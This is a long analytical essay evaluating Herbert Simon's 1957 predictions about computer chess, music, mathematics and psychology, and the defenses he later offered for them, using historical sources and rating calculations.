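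Some experts had doubted that a computer would ever be champion. In 1973 Levy dismissed the idea as fit "only in the pages of a science fiction book", but by 1979 he was sure that it would happen in due course, according to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be…*. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) reports that a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree on the question. Kasparov was asked about an easier test, whether a computer would beat any grandmaster before 2000, and replied "No way". Larsen lost to Deep Thought ten months later, according to an article by Deep Thought's makers, reposted as *Gary K.Kasparov*. Simon had been right since 1957 that a computer could become champion, even though several people who knew far more about chess had disagreed.

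### How much credit the 1994 estimate earns

Simon's 1994 date was more accurate than any other in the table. It was not a consensus view, since Hyatt had moved his forecast the year before to 2010 or later. When Simon gave the date, Kasparov had not yet lost a game to a computer at normal tournament speed.

However, Simon's forecast covered only the next three years or so, and machines had been beating grandmasters since 1988. In March 1993, Hyatt put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 points above the best programs. At 37.6 points a year, the programs would close that gap in five to eight years, between mid-1998 and early 2001. Extending the average rate of progress would therefore have given a date one to four years off, and Simon's forecast was only slightly more accurate.

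The exact year also comes partly from rounding. When the interview appeared, about 36.6 years had passed since the talk, so Simon's ten-year prediction was already off by a factor of 3.66. Rounding that up gives "a factor of four" without any knowledge of chess machines. Simon may have had better reasons, since both Hitech and Deep Thought came from his own university, but he did not give them to Stewart.

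Simon does not seem to have foreseen how the gap would close, as he did not mention a coming leap in speed in his 1994 interview with Stewart. He said that the best chess computer could look at 50 million positions before making a move. That was probably an underestimate, because Deep Thought had reached grandmaster level in 1988 at about 700,000 positions a second, or 126 million in three minutes. In 1997, Simon and Munakata put Deep Blue at 18 billion positions per move, 360 times Simon's earlier figure. By the IBM team's rule, that increase is worth about 510 rating points. Deep Blue's own result shows that the rule overstates the gain at this level, but a machine still running at the speed Simon described would have had little chance in 1997.

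The result also involved some luck. Deep Blue won by a single point, so if one of its wins had been a loss, Kasparov would have won the match and Simon's date would probably have failed. A stricter test would have given a later date. Levy concluded in 1997 only that Deep Blue clearly belonged among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses Swedish ratings and finds that the best machine's rating passed the best human's in 2006. That is 49 years after Simon's talk, nearly five times the ten years he first predicted. The Swedish lists cover programs on ordinary computers and so leave out special machines like Deep Blue, but they show how much the 1997 date depends on counting a single match.

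The 1994 estimate deserves modest credit as a good short-range forecast. It does little to vindicate the prediction in Simon's 1957 talk, because by 1994 he had 37 more years of evidence.

### Whether his dates followed the evidence

Two dated forecasts are too few to show a pattern, but they do show that Simon did not always expect success in ten years. If he had, he would have said 2004 in 1994, but he said 1997. In the nearly 37 years between the forecasts, his predicted date moved 30 years later, so the wait he expected shrank from ten years to about three.

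That is consistent with Simon adjusting his date as he watched the machines improve, but equally with his saying little about dates for decades and working out the factor after he saw that success was near. The 1991 remark is too vague to help decide between these explanations.

Between 1989 and 1993, Hyatt postponed his date by at least ten years and named the chess problem that had changed his mind. The revision turned out to be wrong, but other programmers could examine his reason and dispute it. Simon, by contrast, told Stewart that a shortage of effort explained the lost 30 years, but gave no measurement of how far programs still had to go. The most useful missing evidence would be a dated estimate by Simon from around 1980. If he said 1990 then, he was probably just renewing the ten-year promise, whereas a date in the late 1990s would suggest that he had learned from the programs' slow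 progress.

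## The claim that too little effort went into computer chess

In the *Omni* interview, Simon explained the 30-year delay to Stewart by saying he had found the field so exciting that he expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess", which never came. He called this explanation "my alibi". It is the effort defense, the claim that the prediction assumed growth in research effort that did not happen.

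Simon had been making this claim for decades. In his 1994 article *Computer Chess*, which is on the Dr. Dobb's website, L. Stephen Coles recalls asking Simon about the prediction in the 1960s. Simon seemed embarrassed to be associated with it, but he said he had assumed that more people in artificial intelligence would take up the problem. Since they had not, he thought the prediction was, in Coles's words, "still valid (in terms of 10 years' worth of intellectual effort)". Coles was writing some 30 years after the conversation, and he misquotes the prediction itself, so his wording may not be Simon's. Pamela McCorduck's interviews with Simon and Newell may be a better record. She conducted them in 1974 and 1975 for her history *Machines Who Think*, according to SNAC's archival catalog entry *McCorduck, Pamela*.

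The 1960s version goes further than the 1994 one, in which Simon conceded to Stewart that he had been wrong about chess and offered the lack of effort as an excuse. In the earlier version, as Coles reports it, Simon had not been wrong, because he was counting ten years of work instead of ten years on the calendar. This claim is very hard to test, because ten years of work by one person is a small fraction of ten years of work by a hundred. Unless Simon said which he meant, nobody could have known when the ten years had ended.

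Both versions depend on three premises: that Simon's prediction carried an unstated condition, that this condition was not met, and that a computer would probably have become champion by about 1967 if it had been.

### The missing condition

Simon's 1957 talk gives little support to the first premise. He mentioned only the pace of research at the time, which a listener would have taken to be enough. In the text that Conversable Economist reproduces, he told the audience other research centers were already working on chess, language translation and engineering design. He may well have expected such work to spread, but he did not say his predicted date depended on it.

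Having written one exception, for rules that barred computers from competition, he could have written another.

Predicting how soon people will solve a problem depends largely on estimating how much work they will put into it. If Simon overestimated that work, his forecast was still wrong, even though his mistake was about researchers rather than chess. Every forecast takes some things for granted, and nobody would have held him to his date if a war had closed the computing centers in 1960. But he was unusually well placed to judge how much work researchers would do, because he studied organizations and helped lead one of the few groups in the field.

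### How much work there was from 1957 to 1967

Simon is on firmer ground with the second premise. The Chessprogramming wiki lists five programs from the years between the talk and the deadline:

| Program | Year | People | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein program, IBM | 1958 | Alex Bernstein and three others | Selective |
| NSS, RAND and Carnegie | 1958 | Newell, Shaw and Simon | Selective |
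| Kotok program, MIT | 1962 | Five students, supervised by John McCarthy | Selective |
| ITEP program, Moscow | 1963 | Georgy Adelson-Velsky and colleagues | Brute-force |
| Mac Hack VI, MIT | 1967 | Greenblatt and two co-authors | Selective |

The size of Bernstein's team comes from History of Information and that of Kotok's from the Computer History Museum. Adding Alexander Kronrod in Moscow and George Baylor in Pittsburgh brings the total to about 20 people whose names are easy to find. The list leaves out unfinished programs, theoretical papers and the rest of the Moscow group. (Even Bellman, who had attacked the predictions, published a paper on optimal play in chess and checkers in 1965, which is in a bibliography by Marsland.)

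Few of the 20 worked on chess for long. If each had given it two full years, the total would be 40 person-years, the equivalent of four people working throughout the decade. The true figure for this group is probably lower. Kotok wrote his program for a 1962 bachelor's thesis, and in a 1973 letter in the SAILDART archive, McCarthy agreed that it was "only slightly modified" after he took it to Stanford. It was the American program that lost to the Moscow program in 1966 and 1967. *The Greenblatt Chess Program*, by Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker, dates the start of their work on Mac Hack to mid-November 1966. Mac Hack played in its first tournament about two months later.

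The Computer History Museum says that chess research increased in the early 1960s as students at almost every major university gained access to computers. But five programs in ten years are too few to fairly call "a huge increase."

Some researchers met resistance to their work on computer chess. According to Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), Kronrod had to justify his use of expensive computer time for chess in 1965. He answered that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence, meaning that it could serve the field as the fruit fly had served genetics. According to billwall's *MacHack Attack*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, discouraged Greenblatt from writing a chess program at MIT. McCarthy, in a book review copied on the SWI-Prolog site, complained that research agencies "have trouble with the idea of chess as a Drosophila". His example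 comes from the 1970s, so the resistance continued after Simon's deadline.

### What Simon and Newell did themselves

Simon's own group did little to bring about the increase in effort he expected. Its program NSS took more than an hour over each move, Coles reports, and a ten-year-old beat it ("a pretty bright one, I should add," Simon told Stewart). The group did not go on to build a stronger player, which was not Newell's aim. In his memoir of Newell, Simon writes that after the first burst of programs, Newell turned increasingly to the limitations that kept them from growing into a general theory of the mind.

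Simon told Stewart that he and his colleagues did their early chess work to learn about human play, and MATER, his 1960s program, dealt only with checkmating attacks. Limiting the machine to human methods was a sensible way to study thinking, but a group that wanted to build a champion would have had no reason to do so.

George Baylor, who wrote MATER with Simon, recalled those years in an account reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki. He was a student at Carnegie and a keen chess player when he met Simon in 1959 or 1960. Simon hired him for a summer to work on chess machines, later sent him to Amsterdam to help translate Adriaan de Groot's book on how chess players think, and then supervised his master's thesis on mating combinations. Simon also supervised Baylor's doctorate, on simulating visual imagery, although Baylor knew Simon "would have preferred me to continue working on chess",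 which he attributed to Simon being "stuck with his prediction".

Simon did want more people working on computer chess, and he lost one of the few he had, although Baylor was inferring his supervisor's wishes. By Baylor's account, it was already 1967 or 1968 when this period ended. One more doctoral student would not have turned a program that could play only the end of an attack into a champion.

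### Whether more work would have been enough

The third premise matters most, because too little effort doesn't excuse a prediction that would have failed anyway. One test is how much of the later improvement came from faster machines.

UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, a course page with a timeline of game programs, puts Mac Hack VI at about 10 positions a second. Deep Blue averaged 200 million, which is 20 million times as fast, or 24.3 doublings. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* estimates a gain of 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 73 per doubling (242 × log₁₀ 2). Deep Blue's designers expected 200 points for the same increase, or about 60 per doubling. Over 24.3 doublings, the first estimate gives a gain of 1,767 points and the second 1,460.

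The actual gain was smaller. Mac Hack's highest listed rating was 1493, and Deep Blue's result against Kasparov corresponds to about 2860, a difference of about 1,367 points. By either rule, greater speed alone would account for the whole improvement between the two machines. The rules must overstate the effect of speed, because programmers also learned a great deal in those 30 years, and Simon and Munakata thought added chess knowledge had been decisive in the final year. Even so, the rules suggest that a lack of effort explains little of the delay.

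The same rules, with a third from Coles, show how much faster Mac Hack would have had to be to match Petrosian, the champion in 1967, who was rated 2660. Coles reports estimates that searching one half-move deeper adds as much as 250 rating points below master level (2200) and about 100 above it. Mac Hack would therefore have needed 707/250 + 460/100, or 7.4, extra half-moves. With the branching factor of four or five that Simon and Munakata gave for Deep Blue, it would have had to search between 4^7.4 and 5^7.4 times as many positions.

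| Rule | Speed-up needed | Doublings | Years, at 18 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 242 points per tenfold increase | 66,000 times | 16 | 24 |
| 200 points per tenfold increase | 680,000 times | 19 | 29 |
| Coles, per half-move | 30,000 to 156,000 times | 15 to 17 | 22 to 26 |

The last column, counted from 1967, gives dates between 1989 and 1996, which are probably too early. Coles reports that Deep Thought II, a predecessor of Deep Blue, examined five million positions a second in the early 1990s and was rated a little over 2550. Starting from Mac Hack, the three rules give ratings between about 2630 and 2870 for a machine of that speed. All three overstate how much speed improves play, so Mac Hack needed more speed than they imply.

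More researchers could not have provided this much speed in 1967. Reaching it would have taken at least 30,000 computers like the PDP-6 that ran Mac Hack, even if they could have divided the search perfectly.

Effort could also have gone into special hardware, as it did later. Coles says that most of the best programs of his day examined 5,000 to 10,000 positions a second on ordinary processors, so Deep Thought II's custom chips made it up to 1,000 times as fast. If engineers had somehow given Mac Hack the same advantage in 1967, the three rules would put its rating between about 2090 and 2415. At the top of that range it would have been a strong master, but it would probably have scored only about a fifth of the points against Petrosian.

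The winning project was not very large, which is also a problem for the effort defense. Coles names only four people on the Deep Blue team and reports that Campbell expected the project to cost IBM about a million dollars. The team drew on decades of other people's work, and the final cost may have been higher. But a group about the size of Bernstein's in 1957 was able to build the winning machine once the hardware was fast enough.

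### Whether better rules of thumb could have replaced speed

Simon had a good answer to this calculation, which assumes that programs improve mainly by searching more positions. Under his theory, programs could improve without doing so. Grandmasters play at the highest level while considering about 100 possibilities. Mac Hack could already examine 1,800 in three minutes, so it lacked only the grandmaster's knowledge. People had to find that knowledge and write it down, and Simon said too little human effort had gone into computer chess.

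Some of the record supports him. Kotok's program examined 1,100 positions a minute, or 18 a second, according to UC Irvine. Mac Hack examined only 10 a second, yet the Computer History Museum places it "far above its predecessors". Greenblatt's fifty rules of thumb and other improvements, made in only months of work, evidently more than made up for the lost speed. A defender of Simon could fairly ask what ten such projects might have achieved by 1967. MATER's success with checkmating combinations also supports him.

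But these successes were on the easier parts of the problem. Raising a weak program to average club level takes far less chess knowledge than raising it from there to world champion, and MATER worked in positions with few forcing moves to choose from. No selective program in those years came close to master strength.

Simon's method, selective search, also got a better trial in that decade than the claim of too little effort suggests. Four of the five programs in the list searched selectively, and the fifth, the Moscow program, beat Kotok's. Selective programs still dominated until the early 1970s, when Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship with a fuller search. After that, Ensmenger writes, programmers almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

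Ensmenger's explanation for the change partly supports Simon. Brute-force programs were easy to write and adjust, and they improved with every new generation of hardware, so they won tournaments and attracted more programmers. Ensmenger thinks this drew researchers away from more productive ideas. If he is right, selective search lost support before anyone had fully explored it. However, this happened after Simon's ten years had ended, and it happened because brute force was producing better results.

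A second ten-year forecast roughly tests what more effort could do. Coles recounts that in 1968 McCarthy told David Levy that a program would certainly be able to beat him within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that it would not. This target was much lower than Simon's, since Levy was rated 2440. Interest in computer chess grew considerably over the next decade, with regular tournaments for programs from 1970 onward and a strong team at Northwestern University, but Levy won the bet. Progress also did not speed up as the field grew. The best programs gained about 50 rating points a year from 1967 to 1981 and fewer after that. Simon could reply that most of the new effort went into brute force, which is true from the mid-1970s.

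If Berliner was right, a chess program that did not rely on speed would have to learn the knowledge it needed, because no programmer could supply it by hand. His example of successful learning was Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which became a top player by playing millions of games against itself. He thought this would be much harder in chess.

A program that learns chess by playing millions of games needs little computing speed to play well afterward, but the learning would certainly have been impractical in 1967. Ensmenger gives 84 half-moves as the length of an average game. Mac Hack could look at ten positions in a second. At one second per half-move, a million games would take 84 million seconds, or 2.7 years of running day and night. Several million would take most of Simon's decade, and according to billwall, Greenblatt could use the machine for four hours a day.

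This evidence doesn't rule out that some set of handwritten rules could have produced a champion on the computers of 1967, but Simon's defense relies on a program nobody has shown how to write. Simon partly conceded the point in 1996, when he admitted that he had underrated brute force, and in his undated remark about slow machines. If either explanation is right, having more people work on selective search in the 1960s would not have produced a champion by 1967.

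### What Simon would have had to write

A forecast's condition must be stated in advance to give listeners something to check and to limit what the forecaster can say later. If it is added after the forecast fails, the forecaster can choose it to fit what happened. Simon may sincerely have expected in 1957 that many researchers would rush into computer chess, but his audience had no way to know that.

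For the effort defense to count fully, the first prediction would have needed a condition, such as "If at least fifty people are working full time on chess programs by 1960, a computer will be world champion within ten years." Fifty is only an example, but the condition had to include a number and a date for counting. A vaguer condition, such as "if enough people work on it", would have been no better than none, because any failure could be blamed on too little effort. With a specific condition, a manager in the audience could have seen by 1960 that it had not been met and stopped planning for 1967. If fifty people had been working on chess programs by 1960 and no computer had become champion in time, Simon could not have blamed a lack of effort.

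A condition that Simon put in print before the slow progress became obvious would deserve nearly as much credit as one he stated at the banquet. The most likely place to find one is the 1958 letter in which Simon and Newell answered Bellman's charge that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

Even if Simon had stated a clear condition, he could not have called the prediction "still valid", as he did in Coles's account. A forecast is void when its condition is not met. Simon would not have been wrong about 1967, but nobody would have learned whether fifty people could do it.

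## The claim that the other three predictions came true on time

In all his defenses of the chess prediction, Simon conceded that it had not come true on time, but he maintained that the other three had. He said in Stewart's *OMNI INTERVIEW* (1994) that "all but my chess prediction actually took place in the following ten years". By that count, three of his four predictions were right, an excellent record for forecasts about a field that was barely two years old in 1957.

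Simon restated each prediction as he went, apparently from memory, and his versions differ from what he had told the operations researchers:

| Subject | Wording of 1957 | Wording of 1994 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | "Music of aesthetic interest" | The critics are gone, and considerable value has become interest |
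| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A computer would prove "a significant mathematical theorem" | The theorem need not be new, and the computer need not discover it |
| Psychology | Most theories will be programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | Most theories "would take the form of computer programs" | The second option is gone |

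Anyone reciting a 37-year-old list in conversation will shorten it, and not every change helped Simon. His 1994 version of the psychology prediction is stricter than the original. A loose paraphrase amounts to rescoring only if it changes the verdict, as it does for music and mathematics. For psychology, Simon kept the important word, "most", but then dismissed it, which has the same effect.

Computers had already passed the looser tests, or come very close, when Simon gave his talk, and this is a more serious problem than the wording.

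### Music

Stewart suggested that the verdict on music was rather subjective. "Not at all," Simon replied. He had played records of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata* to "several professional musicians" without identifying the music, and they told him they found it aesthetically interesting. He pointed out that he had never said it had to be great music, "so that passed my test".

Simon's experiment had the merit that his listeners did not know a machine had written the piece. People who know this may mark the music down or be charmed by the novelty. But Simon did not tell Stewart who the listeners were, how many there were or when he played them the piece, and he mentioned no other music for comparison. "Interesting" is also an easy thing for a musician to say to someone who has just put on a record and is waiting for an answer. If Simon had also played a few quartets by composition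 students under the same conditions, the responses would have shown how much the word meant.

The bigger problem is that the "competent judge" Simon cited in his 1957 talk had already found the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting". The later experiment added more judges and a second piece but reached the same verdict. If Simon meant to predict only aesthetic interest, he was predicting something he had just told his audience a computer could do. The natural reading of the talk is that computer music was already interesting and within ten years would be good enough for critics to value it highly.

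Most of the *Illiac Suite* also probably existed by the time Simon said that a computer "will write" such music, so it can't count as fulfilling his prediction. Lejaren Hiller worked on it in 1956 and 1957 with help from Leonard Isaacson, according to an exhibit guide from the University at Buffalo. Music students first performed it on 9 August 1956, according to Berbey's *62 years later, electronic music still created at University*. They presumably played an unfinished version, since Hiller was still working on it the following year. That leaves the *Computer Cantata* of 1963, which Simon credited to Hiller and Isaacson, although Hiller wrote it with Robert Baker.

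It is hard to tell whether critics valued the *Cantata*. Simon cited no review, and the people who later tried to score the prediction cite none from the period. Sullivan could not think of any music that fit the prediction and asked his mailing list for help. Sandberg's reply, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997), proposed a later system, David Cope's EMI. The mathematician Michael Beeson thinks computers passed the music test "much earlier" than Cope's programs, but he names no piece in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, and the test he quotes, "aesthetically satisfying" music, is easier than the one in the printed talk.

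The Buffalo exhibit describes the *Illiac Suite* as the first significant piece of computer music, but that is a judgment about its historical importance, not its musical quality. A review from before November 1967 could still support Simon's claim if the critic praised the music itself and not just the way Hiller had produced it.

There is no good evidence that the music prediction came true on time by its original test, and it probably did not. It did come true by the 1994 test, but a computer had nearly passed that test before Simon made the prediction.

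Simon complained, fairly, that people make the test harder once a program has passed it. He told Stewart that when you say your computer plays pretty good chess, they ask, "But can it do hopscotch?" He also thought "can you do Mozart?" was the wrong question to ask about AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, since creativity comes in degrees. But forecasters shouldn't make the test easier afterward either. Simon's music prediction didn't require a computer to match Mozart, but it did require critics to accept the music, and Simon instead cited musicians he had chosen himself.

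### Mathematics

Simon did not say which theorem he meant, and Stewart did not ask. He most likely meant the Logic Theorist's short proof of theorem 2.85, since he had talked about that program earlier in the interview. He recalled telling Bertrand Russell about it. Russell wrote back that if he and Whitehead had known earlier, they could have saved ten years of their lives.

The Logic Theorist's shorter proof does not fulfill the prediction, because the theorem was old and the proof already existed when Simon made it. *Executable Archaeology* (Shrager, 2026) traces the proof to runs on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer in 1957. Not all logicians were impressed. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, reports that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected a paper Newell and Simon had submitted with the Logic Theorist as a co-author.

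Shrager got a 1963 version of the Logic Theorist running again and gave it 23 theorems to prove. After 20,000 steps on a theorem, it could not start a new approach. It proved 16, including the law of excluded middle, which holds that any statement is either true or false. It failed to prove that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The whole session takes a few seconds on a laptop and would probably have taken hours on the JOHNNIAC.

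These laws are elementary, but the law of excluded middle is clearly significant. Taken literally, Simon's 1994 wording requires only that a computer prove a significant theorem, which the original Logic Theorist had probably done before he made the prediction in 1957. The 1957 prediction was a forecast only because it specified a new theorem.

#### A theorem about cubes

A better candidate came from number theory, in *Machine Proof of a Theorem on Cubic Residues*, by Lehmer, Lehmer and colleagues (1962). The cubic residues of a prime number *p* are the remainders left when the cube of each positive whole number below *p* is divided by *p*. For 13 they are 1, 5, 8 and 12. For 97 they include the consecutive numbers 18, 19 and 20.

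Mathematicians had known since 1928 that every sufficiently large prime has three cubic residues in a row. Lehmer and colleagues identified the 13 primes that do not, the largest of which is 283. For every other prime, the first such run starts at or below 23,532, and for infinitely many primes it starts at exactly that number.

A computer can prove a statement about infinitely many primes because one can work out whether a number is a cubic residue from its prime factors. If 2 and 3 are both cubic residues of *p*, for example, then 1, 2 and 3 are a run of three, which proves the statement for every such prime. Each prime factor falls into one of three classes, so the 55 prime factors used in the program's final run gave 3⁵⁵, or about 1.7 × 10²⁶, possible combinations. A single run of three numbers can cover a vast number of these combinations, so the program had to examine only about 250,000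 cases, which took about 40 minutes on an IBM 7090.

The theorem was certainly new, and the computer helped discover it. The four mathematicians did not know in advance that 23,533 was the right figure, or even that a right figure existed, and they reached it by trying seven different limits. They wrote that they had "aided and abetted the machine" but that the results were "due to the machine".

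The journal's referee commented that this was not a machine proof of the kind sought with the theorem-proving programs then under development, which started from axioms and worked without human help. The four agreed, and remarked that "no really new theorems seem to emerge" from those programs. They submitted the paper in April 1962, more than four years into Simon's ten-year period. Simon's prediction didn't require the computer to start from axioms, so the referee's point does not rule the theorem out. But the prediction specified an "important" theorem, and this one gives a complete answer to a rather narrow question.

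#### SAM's lemma

The strongest candidate is SAM's lemma, a 1966 result in lattice theory. *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics* (Bennett, Easton and colleagues, 1967), a report on work up to September 1966, describes it. The fifth version of SAM (semi-automated mathematics) ran on a PDP-6, as did Mac Hack. A mathematician gave the program some axioms and watched on a screen as it derived consequences, used the simpler ones to shorten the others, and discarded any that had become redundant. The mathematician could stop it at any point to add or delete formulas.

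A lattice is an ordered system in which any two elements *a* and *b* have a join, *a* ∨ *b*, the smallest element above both, and a meet, *a* ∧ *b*, the largest element below both. Some lattices have a lowest element, 0, and a highest, 1. In these, a complement of *a* is an element whose join with *a* is 1 and whose meet with *a* is 0. An element can have several complements, or none. A mathematician named Bumcrot had asked about modular lattices, which obey one extra law. He wanted to know whether *a* ∨ *b* and *a* ∧ *b* must have exactly one complement each if *a* and *b* do, given that *a* ∨ *b* and *a* ∧ *b* have complements at all.

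The answer is yes, and the lemma makes it easy to see why:

1. Take any complement *r* of *a* ∨ *b* and any complement *s* of *a* ∧ *b*.
2. The element *x* = *r* ∨ (*s* ∧ *b*) is a complement of *a*, and *y* = *r* ∨ (*s* ∧ *a*) is a complement of *b*.
3. SAM's lemma states that *x* ∧ *y* = *r*.
4. Since *a* and *b* have only one complement each, *x* and *y* come out the same whichever *r* one starts with. Their meet is therefore always the same, so there is only one possible *r*.

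The same argument with joins and meets exchanged covers *a* ∧ *b*.

Bennett and colleagues reported that the mathematician was guiding SAM through the general theory of modular lattices, with some hope of attacking Bumcrot's question later, and noticed that the program had already proved a formula that answered it. The mathematician had earlier put in a fair amount of effort without seeing the key steps. SAM could not recognize that the formula answered any question. Bennett and colleagues checked the proof by hand and credited the resulting theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V".

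So the program proved a new result within Simon's ten years, and it discovered the lemma in the sense of finding it first. A strict judge would say that discovery also requires knowing what you have found. I would be inclined to overlook this if the lemma had been major, but it settles a question that few mathematicians had asked.

Bennett and colleagues called the result important, but also "a rudimentary demonstration" of what people and machines could do together. It later became famous for how it was found. Beeson quotes a description of it as the first new mathematical result found "with help from an automated theorem prover". Guard, Oglesby and colleagues published a fuller account, *Semi-Automated Mathematics* (1969), in a computing journal. By 1988 the lemma was a test problem for another theorem prover, OTTER, which proved it in under four minutes, according to the files at Netlib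 (1988). Beeson notes that the lemma came within Simon's ten years, but he still dates the prediction's fulfillment to 1996.

The mathematics prediction therefore failed the original test's requirement that the theorem be important, though it came much closer than the chess prediction did. It passes Simon's 1994 test if an old theorem counts. If he meant a new one, "significant" is open to the same doubt as "important".

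### Psychology

On psychology, Simon conceded that "We could quibble about the word most", but said that the General Problem Solver and a number of other programs were "widely accepted".

The word "most" matters because without it, Simon would have been predicting only that some psychological theories would take the form of programs, and at least one already did. He told his audience in 1957 that the Logic Theorist was being used to predict how people behave when they solve the same kind of problem. The popularity of the General Problem Solver doesn't show that most theories were programs either, since a theory can be widely accepted in a field where nearly all the others take quite different forms.

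Nobody who has scored the prediction seems to have counted the theories of 1967. One could easily try by sorting that year's theoretical articles in the main psychology journals by form. The indirect evidence suggests that programs would be a small minority.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein went through the annual reports that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies issued in the 1960s. The Center should have been the most likely place outside Pittsburgh for simulation to catch on, because its co-founder George Miller had also co-written *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), a book so close to Newell and Simon's ideas that they accused Miller and his co-authors of stealing them. Yet the reports mention few papers or symposia on computer simulation, and as late as 1969 the Center ran no cognitive simulations. It used its computer to run experiments. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an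 average of 83 hours a week, including 56 hours of debugging and maintenance.

Simon's own colleagues were not much more enthusiastic. In a letter to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he recalled that from about 1961 he and his colleagues Newell and Green had federal money for computer simulation, for everyone in the department who studied cognition. They told the younger psychologists that this was "the wave of the future". Most of them "did not become believers" and stayed as close as they dared to behaviorism, the older school that explained behavior without reference to mental processes. In 1979 Simon estimated that the number of Carnegie Mellon researchers using the new approach had probably doubled or tripled since about 1973. If most of the department had not adopted it by 1967, it is very unlikely that most of the world's psychologists had.

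Simon also accepted that the change had been slow. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argued that psychologists came to think of the mind as a computer only after they had computers of their own, from the late 1970s. Simon read this argument in the manuscript of their 1996 paper, probably within a few years of the *Omni* interview, and found their account of the delay "convincing". This is hard to reconcile with his claim to Stewart that, apart from a possible quibble, the prediction had come true by 1967.

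Simon would have had a better case if he had remembered the second half of his prediction, which allowed for "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs." That phrase could cover theories that described the mind as working like a program, even if their authors never wrote one. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* would probably qualify, and so would much of the cognitive psychology that came later. But even on this generous reading, the change came at least ten years after the deadline, and it did not include the many psychologists who do not study cognition. Sullivan thought the prediction was hard to assess even in 1997, because psychology is so diverse.

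Gigerenzer and Goldstein say that the prediction was not fulfilled, and they are right that it had not come true by 1967 under the original test. It came true under Simon's test only if "most" means "some", and in that sense it was already true before he made it.

### When the mathematics and music predictions came true

Two of these three predictions have since come true. For mathematics, Sullivan and Beeson both cite the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s about whether three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, proved that they are, running for eight days and producing a 15-line proof. Beeson does not count the four-color theorem of 1976, because the computer only checked 1,476 cases that mathematicians had prepared. The Riemann hypothesis, open since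 1859, is undoubtedly important enough to count, though the Robbins result may not have been. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The next day, 69 years after Simon's talk, "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the computer-checked proof as correct. Only a very strict reading of "discover" could now keep the prediction open, on the grounds that Riemann supplied the statement and Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof. The date for music is less clear. Beeson, writing after 2002, reported that even professors of music could not tell the output of Cope's programs from Mozart, Beethoven and Bach. Critics could hardly deny that such music has considerable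 aesthetic value, although Sandberg thought "computer assisted composition" was probably the best description of Cope's system. If Beeson is right, the music prediction had come true by the early 2000s, about 35 years late.

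## The claim that the predictions were worth making anyway

Simon also defended his predictions as worth making because of what they led people to do, whether or not they came true on time.

The main evidence that Simon argued the predictions were worth making comes from Hans Berliner, the correspondence chess champion, who had laughed at the chess prediction when he first heard it. Berliner became a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon in 1969 and later discussed the prediction with Simon. In his appraisal on the Chessprogramming wiki, he writes that Simon always called such predictions important for science because "they galvanized the field toward certain important goals". Berliner adds that Simon would also bring up Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. Berliner himself thought that making the prediction "was not a very scientific thing to do", and that Simon "always liked being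 there first".

Leonardo is a poor example of someone galvanizing a field, because most of his notebooks stayed unpublished until the nineteenth century. He also didn't say when his flying machines would be achieved. The comparison would suit a claim that computers would someday play great chess, which is much weaker than the ten-year prediction Simon gave the operations researchers.

### The email of 1998

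On 24 September 1998, William Rapaport asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. Rapaport wanted to cite it in a paper on the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. Simon replied with the reference and explained that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test (Rapaport and Simon).

Simon then added, "just for your own information", that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again if he were in the equivalent position today, "and for the same reasons", and added in parentheses, "Some people never seem to learn."

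The joke is probably about himself, since it follows his promise to do the same thing again. Simon evidently knew how the boast would sound to a stranger who remembered that the predicted computer chess champion had taken 40 years. The joke softens the boast without withdrawing it. He wrote the email quickly to someone he apparently did not know, so it would be unwise to read much into the word "highly", but he had said much the same to Stewart four years earlier.

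Simon did not explain what made the exercise successful. He may have meant that the predictions had come true, three of them on time by his own count, or that they had the galvanizing effect Berliner remembered. His mention of "the same reasons" makes the first reading more likely. He told Rapaport to read the entire 1958 article to understand those reasons, and the reasons printed with the predictions are about the state of research.

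### A belief, a target or an advertisement

A prediction can state what the speaker believes, in which case it should be accurate. It can also set a target for other people, as a sales quota does, and a target can do some good even if nobody reaches it. Or it can advertise a field to people who might join or fund it, and then it succeeds if they do.

A single prediction can report a belief, set a target and advertise, but the best date to give depends on the purpose. People reporting a belief should give the date they expect, while people setting a target or advertising may do better with a date close enough to excite their listeners, even if it is unlikely.

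In 1957 Simon presented the predictions as things he believed would happen, and he didn't ask anyone to build a computer chess champion. He was "willing to make" them on the basis of recent programs and the speed of research. In the passages that Conversable Economist reproduces, he also admitted that his claims about heuristic programs were "very strong assertions" and regretted that he could not present the detailed evidence. Right after listing the predictions, he said it was not his aim "to surprise or shock you".

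His quarrel with Richard Bellman supports the same conclusion. Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant for machines. Simon and Newell replied, as quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, that they used these words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", rather than excusing them as color for a banquet speech.

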